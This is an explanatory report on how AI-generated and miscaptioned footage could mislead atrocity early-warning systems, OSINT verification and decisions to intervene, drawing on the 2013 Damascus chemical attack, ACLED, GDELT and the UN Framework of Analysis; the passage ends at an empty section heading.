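# Synthetic media and the reliability of atrocity early warning and intervention decisions

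## From warning to intervention, and the part footage plays

Mass atrocities are large-scale, deliberate violence against civilians, including genocide, crimes against humanity and the gravest war crimes. They usually occur alongside armed conflict, but the *Atrocity Assessment Framework* (2015), US guidance for diplomats and aid workers, treats the two as distinct. Governments and international bodies try to foresee such violence, confirm it once it starts, and decide whether to act. Much of what outsiders learn in the first hours now comes from footage, such as residents' phone video, clips that fighters post, and satellite images. AI can fabricate this kind of footage cheaply.

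On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, a chemical attack killed large numbers of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Nine days later, the White House published its judgement of what had happened and who was responsible, the *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government’s Use of Chemical Weapons*. Officials counted one hundred videos purporting to show the attack, from at least 12 locations. Analysts checked a sample and confirmed that some of the videos matched the times and places described. Officials also trusted the material as a whole because they judged that the Syrian opposition lacked the "capability to fabricate all of the videos", the symptoms verified by medical staff and the other evidence.

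The part of that argument about videos is weaker now, because one person with a video generator could produce a hundred clips of people choking in the street. The part about patients in hospitals has lost much less of its strength.

The ease of fabricating footage could lead a government to act against a mass atrocity that never happened, or give it grounds to doubt a real one and wait. It could also change little, if governments decide mainly on interest and political will, whatever the footage shows.

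### The chain from warning to decision

Early warning is the collection and analysis of signs that mass atrocities may occur, and the communication of that analysis to people who could act. Communication is part of the definition because, as Woocher (2007) argues in *Early Warning for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities*, weakness there can largely cancel out good analysis. The Genocide Prevention Task Force, a US panel led by Madeleine Albright and William Cohen, wanted early warning to start with a scan of the whole world, long before there is any violence to film. USIP's *Early Warning*, a chapter of the panel's report, describes the common idea of early warning as an alarm just before disaster as much too limited.

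That scan is a risk assessment, which estimates, usually once a year, how likely a country is to suffer a new mass killing. It is based on slow-changing conditions, such as a history of mass violence, autocratic rule or an ideology that excludes part of the population. The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, ranks countries this way from public data. It counts an event as a mass killing when an armed group's deliberate actions cause the deaths of at least 1,000 civilians within a year, and those civilians were targeted as members of a specific group. US intelligence agencies write their own confidential assessment. D'Alessandra (2025), in *What the White House and Congress Can Do*, describes a White House-led task force that draws on both.

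It is unclear how much of that US system still works. Kim Hart and D. Wes Rist, who left government in April 2025, wrote in The Hill's *Trump is undermining his own law that prevents mass atrocities* that the administration had laid off, reassigned, retired or put on leave nearly all its atrocity experts and had missed the deadline for its yearly report to Congress. They are hardly neutral about their former offices, but the missed report is a matter of record. In Britain, *The Atrocity Crimes Review* (2026), by the Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes, an independent group of lawyers, parliamentarians and policy advisers, calls for a national strategy.

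Footage contributes almost nothing to a risk assessment, but the assessment affects how analysts interpret later footage. Woocher advises them to err on the side of caution when events are unclear in a country with many risk factors, and to worry less about the same events in a country with few. An ambiguous video from a high-risk country therefore deserves more attention than an identical one from a low-risk country.

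The next step is an alarm, a warning that violence is imminent or has begun in a particular place. UN officials, human rights organisations, embassies and local residents all raise alarms. In November 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned of a "widening risk of further atrocity crimes" against Palestinians, according to *UN warns of growing risk of atrocities by Israel against Palestinians* (2026), an AFP report. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a research and advocacy organisation, publishes a weekly bulletin, and *Atrocity Alert No. 497* (2026) covers renewed fighting in northern Ethiopia. Some alarms reach a decision-making body before the worst happens. In July 2026 the UN Human Rights Council held an emergency session on the danger to the Sudanese city of El Obeid. Human Rights Watch's *UN Human Rights Council Holds Landmark Session to Prevent Atrocities*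 (2026) records that rights groups had asked the council to meet before atrocities occurred rather than afterwards.

A warning of atrocities does not require footage. In August 2026, a UN commission warned that risk factors were converging in South Sudan, citing ceasefire violations, an unimplemented peace deal and a rush to elections, according to allAfrica's *As Elections Near, South Sudan Risks New Atrocity Crimes, Warns Rights Probe* (2026). Footage adds detail and speed. Satellite images can reveal arms shipments, gathering troops and burned villages in places the authorities have closed to outsiders. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Relationship between Digital Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2024) cites North Korea, which denies having political prison camps that satellite images have located. Phone video depends on a working network, which governments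 can cut. Ethiopia's government took some six million people offline for two and a half years after war broke out in the north in November 2020. A lack of video from a region is therefore weak evidence that nothing is happening there.

Woocher writes that people who issue warnings risk either neglecting a situation that escalates or "crying wolf" over one that does not. The task force adds that earlier warnings usually come with lower confidence, which makes them easier for officials to dismiss.

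After the alarm, someone has to confirm that a mass atrocity has taken place or is under way. This falls to intelligence agencies, journalists, human rights organisations and UN fact-finding missions. Stahn and Harwood (2014) describe the UN missions as establishing "context, facts and events" and reporting on whether the state concerned can deal with the violations. Confirmation is broader than verification, which means establishing that footage is authentic and shows the place, time and event claimed. Investigators can verify a clip of ten bodies in a street and still not know whether the killing was large-scale or systematic. The task force thought that telling systematic killing from the general violence of a war was one of the hardest distinctions analysts have to make.

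Footage probably matters most when officials are trying to confirm an atrocity, because it arrives before better evidence. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Syria* (2013), an official explained that the assessment included no blood or tissue samples from the victims because collecting them takes longer. Meanwhile, the administration relied on videos, doctors' accounts and a humanitarian organisation's report that three Damascus hospitals had received about 3,600 patients in under three hours. The videos alone would have been weak evidence because, as officials conceded, the signs visible on the bodies were "consistent with, but not unique to", exposure to a nerve agent.

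Videos of the dying in Damascus did not show who had fired the rockets. To attribute the attack, officials relied on satellite detection of launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first report on social media, an intercepted conversation, and intelligence about chemical weapons personnel in the three days before the attack. Footage can help with attribution when it captures uniforms, vehicles, a launch site or the perpetrators' faces. Footage of victims seldom helps, and it makes up a large share of what residents are able to film.

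Political leaders or the UN Security Council decide whether to intervene. On the day the Obama administration published its high-confidence finding, its officials told reporters that the president had not yet settled on a course of action. At this stage footage serves more as pressure than as evidence, since leaders know that voters have seen it too. D'Alessandra and the task force both observe that a government's options narrow and grow costlier once violence has begun. Footage of killing exists only after that point, so it is most plentiful when the less costly options have mostly gone.

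### Four things people call fake footage

The phrase "fake footage" covers at least four different things, and a check that exposes one may miss another.

Synthetic media is images, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered, such as a video showing a massacre in a village where nobody died. Most examples so far come from politics rather than atrocity. Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities* cites hundreds of videos in which AI-generated news presenters spread government propaganda in Venezuela.

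Miscaptioned footage is real footage presented as showing a different place, time or event, such as a clip of a burning market in one war reposted as last night's shelling in another.

A staged scene is real footage of a performance, such as volunteers posing as corpses under sheets. The stated place and date may be correct even though the event was faked.

Real footage with deceptive framing shows the right event at the right place and time, but misleads through its context or what the editor left out. For example, a clip of soldiers firing into a crowd might begin just after gunmen in the crowd opened fire.

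*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) counts true footage with deceptive narration as a kind of deepfake and calls it "contextual distortion". For judging atrocity footage, it seems better to keep the two apart. Software that looks for traces of AI won't find any in real footage that is miscaptioned or staged, and a deceptively framed clip can pass checks of its authenticity, place and time. Propagandists used miscaptioned, staged and deceptively framed footage long before AI. AI generators make fakes cheaper and more numerous, and Gazis and colleagues note that generating a fake costs less than thoroughly authenticating a file. Wrongdoers can also dismiss real evidence more easily when people know that convincing fakes exist (the "liar's dividend").

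Just Security cites a warning from Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, that propagandists could also place fabricated episodes between real events to tell a persuasive story. A government that verified only the real events could end up believing the fabricated ones too.

### The responsibility to protect

The main international standard for acting on warnings of atrocities is the responsibility to protect. An international commission coined the phrase in a 2001 report published by IDRC, a Canadian research agency, and world leaders adopted a version of the principle in 2005. Under the UN General Assembly's *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly*, each state must protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Other states should help it do so and support the UN in building an early warning capability. If peaceful means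 are inadequate and a state is "manifestly failing" to protect its people, governments declared themselves prepared to take collective action through the Security Council "on a case-by-case basis". This wording does not oblige the Council to act. In July 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres complained that warning signs are too often ignored and that responses are often "too little, too late", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for stronger action to prevent mass atrocities* (2026).

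### The range of intervention

Intervention does not have to mean war, and the evidence a government needs depends on what it proposes to do. The more harm a mistaken intervention would cause, the more likely an atrocity should be before a government acts.

Public condemnation requires the least evidence, because a foreign minister can word a statement conditionally and correct it the next day with some loss of credibility.

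Sanctions vary in how much attribution they require. Freezing a particular commander's assets or barring that person from travel is a mild measure, but it requires attribution to an individual, which is a demanding standard. Blanket economic sanctions need less precision, but the commission warned in the IDRC report that they cause civilians hardship far out of proportion to their effect on leaders. An arms embargo on every party to a conflict requires no attribution, though it tends to favour whichever side already has the weapons.

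Peacekeepers usually deploy with the host state's consent, and evidence of danger alone may be enough to send them. The commission's model was a preventive UN force in Macedonia, which went in to keep violence from starting.

The commission reserved military force for large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, "actual or apprehended", and declined to put a number on "large scale". It ruled out force in response to systematic racial discrimination or the mass imprisonment of political opponents, but allowed that sanctions might suit those cases. It accepted force before any killing if there was "clear evidence of likely large scale killing", because otherwise outsiders would have to wait for a genocide to begin.

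Just cause was one of six criteria, along with right authority, right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects of success. Footage is mainly evidence of just cause. Even an authentic, complete and clear video of a massacre would not show whether an invasion was likely to save anyone.

The commission also foresaw the problem of false evidence. It expected competing "facts" in many crises, often produced to mislead outside opinion, and could think of no institution able to settle them beyond doubt. The Red Cross was the obvious neutral judge but refused the role, to protect its access and its distance from politics. The commission fell back on reports by UN agencies and credible organisations and, "where time allows", a special fact-finding mission. Governments often lack that time and rely on footage instead.

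False or doubtful footage should therefore affect mild and severe measures differently. A single convincing fake might be enough to prompt a condemnation but far from enough to prompt a bombing campaign. It should take much less doubt about footage to block the use of force than to block a statement.

### Manipulation, paralysis and unwillingness

Here, manipulation means that a government acts, or acts differently, because it believed false evidence. This need not involve war. A government is also manipulated if it lifts sanctions on an army because a fabricated video led it to believe that rebels carried out a massacre.

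Decision paralysis occurs when a government fails to act, or acts late, because it doubts the evidence, but would have acted on evidence it trusted. If officials would have done nothing even with the same facts from a source they fully believed, the cause was unwillingness, and better verification would have changed nothing. The warning-response gap is the failure to act on a warning that officials received and understood.

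Outsiders struggle to tell real doubt from unwillingness, because an unwilling government has good reason to claim doubt. The task force found that parts of the US government "actively resist learning" about grave risks of atrocity. Some officials want to avoid entanglement, and others want to shield their superiors, since a leader who never heard of a danger is easier to defend than one who knew and chose not to act. Uncertain footage helps both groups avoid acknowledging a risk.

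A government's conduct gives some clues about whether doubt or unwillingness explains its inaction. A government in real doubt has a motive to resolve it by pointing satellites at the site or pressing for investigators to be let in. It should also be willing to take steps that need little evidence, and to act once the doubt is resolved. When a government seeks no further information and will not issue even a conditional statement, unwillingness is the more likely explanation.

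These clues can mislead when a government is divided. If half a cabinet wants to act and half does not, a plausible claim that the video is fake may let the reluctant half prevail. Doubt would then have caused the inaction, even though many cabinet members had never wanted to act.

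## Which warning methods fabricated footage can mislead

A fabricated clip can damage early warning in three ways. It can cause a false alarm, meaning a warning of violence that is neither happening nor imminent. It can contribute to a missed alarm, when analysts overlook or discard signs of real violence. It can also take up analysts' time, even if they reject every fake.

How badly fabricated footage can mislead a warning method depends on what material the method uses and who checks it. Yearly statistical rankings are hardly exposed. The most exposed method is software that turns news reports or social media posts into warnings without a human check.

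### Statistical risk assessments

The Early Warning Project ranks countries by asking which of them look most like past countries that were a year or two away from a mass killing. The Early Warning Project's *Methodology* sets out the steps. Staff list mass killings by states since 1960 and by other armed groups since 1989, and collect data on what countries were like beforehand. They trained several algorithms on the years up to 2015 and tested them on data that the algorithms had not seen. They settled on logistic regression, which multiplies each characteristic of a country (x) by a weight (β), adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

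p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))

The software picks the weights that best fit the historical record, with a penalty on large weights ("elastic-net" regularization) that can shrink some of them to zero. Mass killings are rare, so without the penalty the weights could easily reflect coincidences in a few past cases rather than real patterns.

The Early Warning Project uses 38 variables from about a dozen sources. They include population size, infant mortality, coup attempts, battle deaths, and scores for censorship and political killings from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that collects experts' ratings of each country's politics. The Project chooses variables that help with prediction, so high infant mortality raises a country's estimated risk even though the Project does not claim that it causes mass killing.

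The Early Warning Project's latest ranking, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, covers 2025–26 and came out in December 2025. Myanmar, Chad and Sudan rank highest, followed by India, Burkina Faso and Pakistan. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that India's estimated chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026 was 7.5%, so a new mass killing is unlikely even in the country ranked fourth of 168. For a country where mass killing is already under way, such as Sudan, the figure is the chance of a further one, by a different perpetrator or against a different group. The ranking excludes killing across borders, such as Russian forces' killing of Ukrainian civilians and killings in the war between Israel and Hamas.

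When the Early Warning Project tested its model on past years, about two in three of the countries that suffered a new mass killing had ranked in the top 30, according to its *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024). Only about two countries a year suffer one, so nearly all of the 30 do not have one in any given year, and about a third of the countries that do are not on the list. Fabricated footage does not cause these errors.

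The Project's data also lag too far behind events for viral footage to matter much. The 2025–26 edition uses data about 2024, so a clip posted in March 2025 could influence only the following edition. Researchers compile the data for that edition after the end of 2025, and by then investigators will have had months to expose the clip as fake.

Fabricated footage would most likely affect the 38 variables through the Early Warning Project's own list of mass killings, which supplies six of them. The Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings Through 2023* explains that staff add an entry only once a campaign of killing reaches 1,000 deaths. They draw on public datasets, media reports, and reports by governments, international organisations and NGOs, and sometimes consult experts. When in doubt, they presume that no new mass killing has begun. A forger would therefore have to invent a thousand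 deaths and deceive most of those sources.

The same rule makes a missed alarm somewhat more likely. If perpetrators cast enough doubt on the evidence of a real campaign, staff will leave it off the list, and the country's estimated risk will be too low in later years. The statisticians lose almost no time to fakes, because they don't work from footage. These are inferences from how the Project builds its ranking, but fairly safe ones.

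### Event datasets

Event datasets are much faster and more detailed. Each entry records one incident, such as a raid or a protest, with the date, place, groups involved and often the number of deaths. Analysts use them to spot rising violence, and researchers use them to forecast it. ACLED and GDELT, two of the best known, differ mainly in how much of the data people check.

ACLED (the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project) relies on around 200 human researchers, according to *LEMONADE* (2025), a paper on a dataset built from ACLED's records. They draw on more than 3,000 sources, ACLED's head of data collection said in a conference talk, *Assessing Challenges* (Hart, 2025). Each event is coded by a researcher who knows the region, and then a regional manager and a global team review the entry.

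ACLED's researchers use social media accounts they have vetted rather than collecting posts in bulk (*Sourcing*, 2023). If an armed group reports a large or unusual event, they look for other sources, since others should have noticed it too. They accept Telegram reports about Islamic State from Iraq, for example, but not from Burkina Faso, where the group has little presence. A fabricated video from an unknown account should therefore not get into ACLED's data.

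A fake is more dangerous when a vetted source believes it. ACLED's researchers compare reports but don't independently verify events (ACLED, 2023). If a respected local outlet and a respected activist both believe the same fake clip, a researcher could count it as two confirmations. Users of the data have some protection because each entry lists the kinds of source behind it, so they can exclude events based only on social media.

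ACLED's quality team checked 1,265 randomly chosen events against the coding rules and found five with the wrong event type and 32 with missing entities, such as a group involved. Fewer than 1% of individual data points were wrong. But the check tested whether researchers had applied the rules correctly, so a correctly coded report of a massacre that never happened would have passed.

Nobody has a complete list of real events to compare the datasets with. *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* (Miller, Kishi and colleagues, 2022), written by people who curate such datasets, discusses concerns that collection methods omit, inflate or misrepresent events. Curators also dispute each other's comparisons. Öberg (2025), defending the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, called a comparison between its data and ACLED's misleading and factually wrong.

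GDELT (the Global Data on Events, Language and Tone) is a database that software compiles from news articles, with little or no human supervision, by extracting who did what to whom, and where. The newer version updates every 15 minutes. *CEHA* (2024), a paper on conflict events in the Horn of Africa, puts GDELT's size at 563 million events, over 400 times as many as ACLED.

GDELT contains many errors even without deliberate fabrication. *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (2026) cites an assessment that found about 55% accuracy across key fields and about 20% redundant data. Northeastern University reported on a study by David Lazer and colleagues, which found that GDELT and ICEWS, another automated event database, rarely recorded the same protests in Latin America. Beieler (2013), however, argued that GDELT probably has many false positives but misses fewer real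 events than other datasets do.

The event software works on text, so a video gets into GDELT only when a news site writes about it. An article reporting that soldiers shot 50 villagers can produce an entry for soldiers shooting villagers, even if the reporter added that nobody had confirmed the video. A later article debunking the video describes the same massacre and might produce another entry. A propagandist could also skip the video and generate fake articles. *Audiovisual Generative AI and Conflict Resolution* (Vazquez Llorente, Gildea and anlen, 2024), a report for the human rights organisation WITNESS, puts the time needed to generate 100 fake articles at five minutes.

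GDELT's errors can then pass into forecasts. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022) turns GDELT events into 100 data series for predicting changes in conflict deaths. It counts each event only once, however many outlets covered it, but it also weights events in several ways, including by how often the media mentioned them. With that weighting, a viral fake would count for more than a real killing that got little coverage.

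Ordinary errors in GDELT probably far outnumber errors from fabricated footage. Fabrication is still a separate problem because the errors a propagandist introduces all push the total in the same direction, whereas ordinary errors partly cancel out when an analyst adds up events across a country.

Errors in event data can also reach the yearly risk assessment. When the Early Warning Project decided that militant Islamists in Burkina Faso had begun a mass killing, it cited ACLED's count of over 1,200 civilians killed in 2023. That count is close enough to the 1,000-death threshold that a few invented massacres could change a similar decision.

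The clearest documented cause of missed events is the loss of real sources. ACLED reports that a source behind about 25% of its events in the Democratic Republic of Congo went offline in November 2023, and that coverage has suffered since. Hart attributed a decline in local sources elsewhere to funding cuts, crackdowns on independent reporting and a shift towards social media. With fewer local reporters, analysts also have fewer ways to check a suspicious clip.

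Hart named disinformation and political control of the media as central challenges. ACLED responds mainly by building direct relationships with local journalists and monitoring groups, which takes a lot of staff time. Hart's account is reasonable evidence that falsehoods use up analysts' time, but it comes from one manager and covers disinformation of every kind, not just fabricated footage.

Competition may push the field towards less checking. Hart pointed to AI-driven datasets that offer speed but are sometimes less transparent or rigorous. GDELT Cloud, a service built on GDELT's stream of articles, automatically generates records of conflict events and sorts them into ACLED's categories. Its documentation is clear that the data are not ACLED's, but a hurried analyst who sees familiar categories could easily assume that people had checked the entries.

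### The UN Framework of Analysis

Many analysts assess risk by judgement, using a list of warning signs. The main international list is the UN's Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes, published in 2014. It has 14 risk factors, eight common to all atrocity crimes and six specific to genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Each factor has its own indicators. UN investigators used the framework in Burundi and Myanmar, according to *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2022), a review by the Stimson Center, a US think tank.

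Fabricated evidence of intent is probably a greater danger here than fabricated footage of killing. One genocide indicator covers official documents, media records and other material that reveals an intent to destroy a group, and a short recording could strongly influence that assessment. In August 2023 an anonymous TikTok account began posting dozens of "leaked recordings" of Sudan's former ruler, Omar al-Bashir, which Vazquez Llorente and colleagues list as AI impersonations. If someone forged a general's voice ordering troops to wipe out a minority, an analyst could reach the wrong conclusion about intent, which separates genocide from other mass killing. The other indicators, including arms purchases, changes to domestic laws and growing rights violations, offer some protection because a forger can't easily fake them.

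The Stimson Center's researchers examined whether new technology had made six of the Framework's 14 risk factors outdated. They judged the Framework still useful, but found that it lists signs without explaining how analysts should detect them. Its indicators of preparation for atrocities include propaganda and inflammatory language but not deepfakes, so the researchers proposed adding them, along with guidance on tools for identifying manipulated media.

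The review also criticised the reliance on official documents and media records. In Myanmar, the military ran much of its campaign against the Rohingya minority through unofficial accounts, which analysts could miss if they focused on official statements. Searching anonymous accounts too would have caught more of that campaign, but it would also let in more forgeries like the al-Bashir recordings. Analysts therefore have to balance the risk of missing warnings against the risk of raising false alarms, and every additional account takes time to check. The Stimson Center's researchers relied on a close reading of the Framework and did not test how well analysts using it handle fakes.

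### Satellites and other sensors

Remote monitoring means watching a place from a distance, usually by comparing satellite images of the same spot on different dates. The Stimson Center lists its use in South Sudan, the Central African Republic and Myanmar, among other places, and Yale researchers used it to follow the siege of El Fasher in Sudan.

Vazquez Llorente and colleagues note that AI can generate and alter satellite images. Analysts are mainly at risk from images that reach them through social media, a news site or a government press office. When they order images from a satellite company, they receive the file directly and can ask another company for an image of the same coordinates.

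A fabricated image of a burned village could cause a false alarm, but probably a short one, because the next genuine image would show the roofs intact. Fake images of things that move are harder to refute, because a later image of an empty road doesn't show that a column of trucks was never there. Analysts can't refute a fake phone video of a shooting with later footage either, since nobody can go back and film the street at the time of the supposed shooting.

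A government could also cause a missed alarm by publishing a fabricated image of an undamaged village to rebut reports of a massacre. This should work only if analysts have no image of their own, for instance because cloud covered the site or nobody ordered one in time. Either kind of fake would make analysts spend time and money ordering new images.

These are plausible concerns rather than measured effects. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues cite technical research showing that such fakes are possible, but no cases in which one misled analysts.

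Data that go straight from a sensor to its users would be even harder to fake. The satellites that detected rocket launches near Damascus in 2013 sent their data to the US government, so faking a launch would have required breaking into a military system.

### Language models that summarise social media

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can condense thousands of posts into a page for an analyst. A Just Security article argues for using them in early warning because analysts have more material than they can read. The software could pick out patterns of hate speech or unrest that analysts would otherwise miss, particularly in countries that intelligence agencies treat as a low priority. The article includes no measurements of how well this works. Its example from the US government is StateChat, a State Department system for streamlining administrative work.

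The benefit may well be greatest in neglected countries, but so is the danger, because fewer specialists would notice that a summary was wrong.

Suppose someone posts a fabricated video of a massacre and 4,000 accounts repost it with comments. A poor summary might state that thousands of users are reporting a massacre in the town, when only one person reported it. Unless the software traces the posts back to a single file, the reposts will look like corroboration. The comments make this worse because people describe events they saw in a video much as they describe events they saw in person. A propagandist who knew an agency used such software could also write posts to influence its summaries.

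The software could also hide real violence. If an agency sets it to filter out dubious material, it might drop a genuine video because many commenters call it fake. An analyst who wrongly rejects a video can reconsider, but one who works from summaries might never learn that the video exists.

Summaries could save analysts time or add to their work overall, because they reduce reading but someone still has to trace important claims to their origin. Tracing takes much less work if the software links every claim to the earliest post behind it. Newer models will probably make fewer crude errors, and many can examine the video itself as well as the text around it. Examining the video would help with clips that contain visible mistakes, but an accurate description of a convincing fake would still describe a massacre that never happened.

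### When the fake is itself a warning sign

Fabricated footage can also be evidence that real violence is coming. Suppose a video shows members of a minority murdering children from the majority, and investigators establish that AI generated it and that no children died. The minority may still be in more danger, because someone is trying to persuade its neighbours that it is a threat. If analysts mark the clip as false and move on, they may miss an atrocity against the minority that the clip helps to cause.

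Stimson Center researchers warned in 2022 that deepfakes could show invented declarations of war or invented violence between ethnic or religious groups, and so help perpetrators justify violence and recruit people quickly. In *Synthetic Media as a Risk Factor for Genocide*, Albader (2025) argues that the Genocide Convention and other existing treaties are insufficient, and calls for a targeted ban on synthetic media likely to incite violence or genocide.

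There is good evidence that false and hateful material can contribute to mass violence. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya, and online disinformation played a part in anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka in 2018. Neither required AI-generated video. It is much less clear how much AI adds, and Albader argues from historical examples and recent events rather than from a measured effect.

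In 2024, Vazquez Llorente and colleagues catalogued AI-generated material that included fake images of victims in Israel and Palestine and videos in Mali about domestic politics and France's presence there. They thought malicious actors had so far made only limited use of the technology. Fake images of victims can win sympathy for one group, stir up hatred of another, or both, so analysts need a way to tell which fakes point to danger.

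The most useful clues are probably who is accused in the footage, who is spreading it and whether they call for revenge. A fake that army officers and militia leaders share on the same morning suggests preparation for violence. The same fake posted by a stranger for advertising money suggests much less about anyone's plans, although it could still lead to killings if the audience is angry enough.

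Analysts can't yet give AI-generated incitement a statistical weight, as they can with infant mortality. The Early Warning Project thinks dangerous speech might help predict mass killing, but leaves it out of the model because no data cover nearly all countries over several decades. The record of AI-generated incitement is far shorter. Hateful fakes are also likely to be far more common than mass killings, so treating each one as a warning would produce mostly false alarms.

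An inciting fake is therefore better treated as a reason to monitor a place more closely, especially one with other signs of danger, such as arms purchases or new discriminatory laws. Closer monitoring takes few resources and doesn't depend on anyone believing the video, but it requires analysts to keep the clips they debunk and record who first posted each one and who passed it on.

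## How investigators verify footage

Open-source investigation means working out what happened from material that anyone can obtain, such as social media posts, public maps and commercial satellite images. It gained prominence during the Arab Spring of 2011 and the Syrian civil war, when reporting in person became too dangerous, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* (2026). The main international guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley, and issued in final form in 2022.

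Investigators usually start by collecting every available image of an incident, one investigator told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). They then check where each clip came from, where and when it was filmed, and whether it matches other evidence. A forger could defeat some of these checks easily, but defeating others would require a conspiracy.

### The earliest copy and the uploader

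Investigators look for the earliest copy of a clip by searching for matching frames and following reposts back. If a clip captioned as last night's market fire was already online two years ago, the caption is false. Under the Berkeley Protocol, investigators should describe the earliest copy they find as the "first copy found online", because someone may have deleted an earlier one or shared it in a private messaging group.

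Searching for earlier copies of footage is a good way to catch miscaptioned material, but it can't detect a newly generated scene, which has no earlier copy.

Next, investigators check whether the uploader's other posts suggest that the uploader is in the country, and whether the uploader has ties to a party to the conflict. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) also describes using platforms' transparency features to work out where accounts are really located. A forger needs an account with a long local history, and because AI can write posts but can't make an account older, the forger has to buy one, hack one or run one for months.

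An easy way to spread a fake clip is to send it anonymously to a real activist, who then posts it in good faith. Investigators can counter this by asking whether the uploader filmed the clip and, if not, who sent it. They can also ask for the original file, which usually contains metadata (the time, device and sometimes location of recording) that social media platforms often remove. One team reconstructing a shooting at a protest gathered 1,300 photos and videos from the devices that had recorded them, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan.

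Investigators ask for the original file, but metadata are easy to edit, so the request is most useful for the other evidence the source can provide. Someone who was there often has other clips from around the same time and can answer questions about the location. A forger would have to invent all of this consistently.

### Place and time

Investigators work out where a clip was filmed by matching its buildings, road layouts, hills and masts with satellite images and street photographs. A match used to be strong evidence that the clip was authentic as well, because nobody could easily fake a real street.

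In late 2025, WITNESS staff judged in the Reuters Institute article *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* that video generators still generally couldn't reproduce a real location well enough to pass rigorous checks. They expected this limit to disappear, and generators have improved since.

Many video generators accept a photograph as a starting point, so a forger can supply a real picture of a street and have the software add soldiers and bodies. The buildings will then match satellite images of the street. Mistakes are more likely where the camera turns towards something outside the original photograph, because the software has to invent it. Matching the edges of the scene is therefore a better test than matching its most recognisable building.

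AI has also made investigators' work faster. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave AI models 52 previously unpublished photos and asked for a single set of coordinates for each. The best models placed more than half of the photos within 25 kilometres. Several models placed at least 10 photos within one kilometre, but none came close to reliably finding the exact spot. The models can therefore help narrow a search, but a person still has to match the buildings.

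The photos in that test were all real, so it didn't measure whether the models could detect a fake. In 2025, WITNESS staff generated a grainy "CCTV" clip of the Gaza border and gave it to ChatGPT, which suggested two real border crossings and did not identify the scene as artificial. Newer models may do better, but an investigator who asks only where a scene is may get a plausible answer about a place that doesn't exist.

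To fix the time, investigators measure shadows and compare the sky with weather records. If an object of height h casts a shadow of length s on flat ground, the sun's elevation e follows from

tan e = h / s

If a person's shadow is as long as they are tall, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. On a known date at a known place, the sun is at that height at most twice, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which.

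Forgers can use the same sun calculators and weather archives as investigators, or set the scene at night or under heavy cloud, when there are no shadows to measure. This makes the check easy to defeat on purpose, although careless forgers will still fail it.

Recent changes to a place are harder to fake because the forger has to know about them. WITNESS staff edited a photo of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned in July 2025, to show the building intact with an October 2025 timestamp. Google's Gemini accepted the date until they asked whether the building still looked like that. A resident would have spotted the problem immediately. In a city under bombardment, a forger would need to know which walls had fallen by the date claimed for the footage.

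### Independent clips of the same event

Several people often film the same explosion from different places. Investigators line up the clips and check that the smoke, the damage and the order of events agree. They can also check whether the delay between the flash and the bang fits the phone's distance from the blast. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so a phone 160 metres away records the bang roughly half a second after the flash, and a phone a kilometre away about three seconds after.

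Malachy Browne helped found the New York Times' visual investigations team. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, he described how the team recently used videos that appeared within about 30 minutes of each other to confirm that a school in Iran and the military site beside it had been hit in the same wave of attacks.

To defeat this check, a forger has to show one invented event from several positions without contradictions, which was difficult until recently. *Plenoptic Video Generation* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier systems could re-render a video from a new camera position, but they generated each view separately, so the parts of the scene that the source video didn't show came out differently each time. The paper's own system keeps those parts consistent by reusing earlier views when it generates a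 new one. It produces 93 frames at a time, only a few seconds of video, at low resolution.

*AnyView* (2026), another January paper, still described video generators as weak at keeping views consistent in fast-changing real scenes. By June, *Track2View* (2026) had cut errors in camera position by 61–72% and in camera rotation by 30–65% compared with leading methods, on a test set of 400 videos. None of these researchers tested whether their videos would fool an investigator. Chaotic scenes with crowds and rubble are probably among the hardest to fake, but investigators can't rely on that difficulty for long.

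Faking independent witnesses will stay difficult for longer than faking matching clips. Five matching clips are weak evidence if they all came from new accounts on the same evening, so a forger needs five believable uploaders who don't appear to know each other. A large massacre in a city where phones still work should also produce many clips, so a single clip from a crowded square would be suspicious. That inference doesn't hold where the government has cut the network.

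### Witnesses, patients and fragments

The hardest evidence to fake lies outside the footage. Investigators can interview witnesses separately about what happened before and after a clip, then compare their accounts. Hospital records show how many patients arrived, when, and with what injuries. Munition fragments can identify a weapon and sometimes its manufacturer. A CNN investigator told Fortune (2023) that fragments also turn up in footage people shot for other reasons.

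A forger working remotely can't put patients in hospital beds or steel in a crater, but might be able to impersonate a witness on the phone with a cloned voice. Phone interviews are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be, unless someone trustworthy can vouch for the witness.

A government or armed group that controls the area can coach witnesses, restrict access to hospitals, and plant or remove fragments. Physical evidence is therefore a good safeguard against deception by an anonymous propagandist but a much weaker one against whoever controls the area.

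### Small edits to real footage

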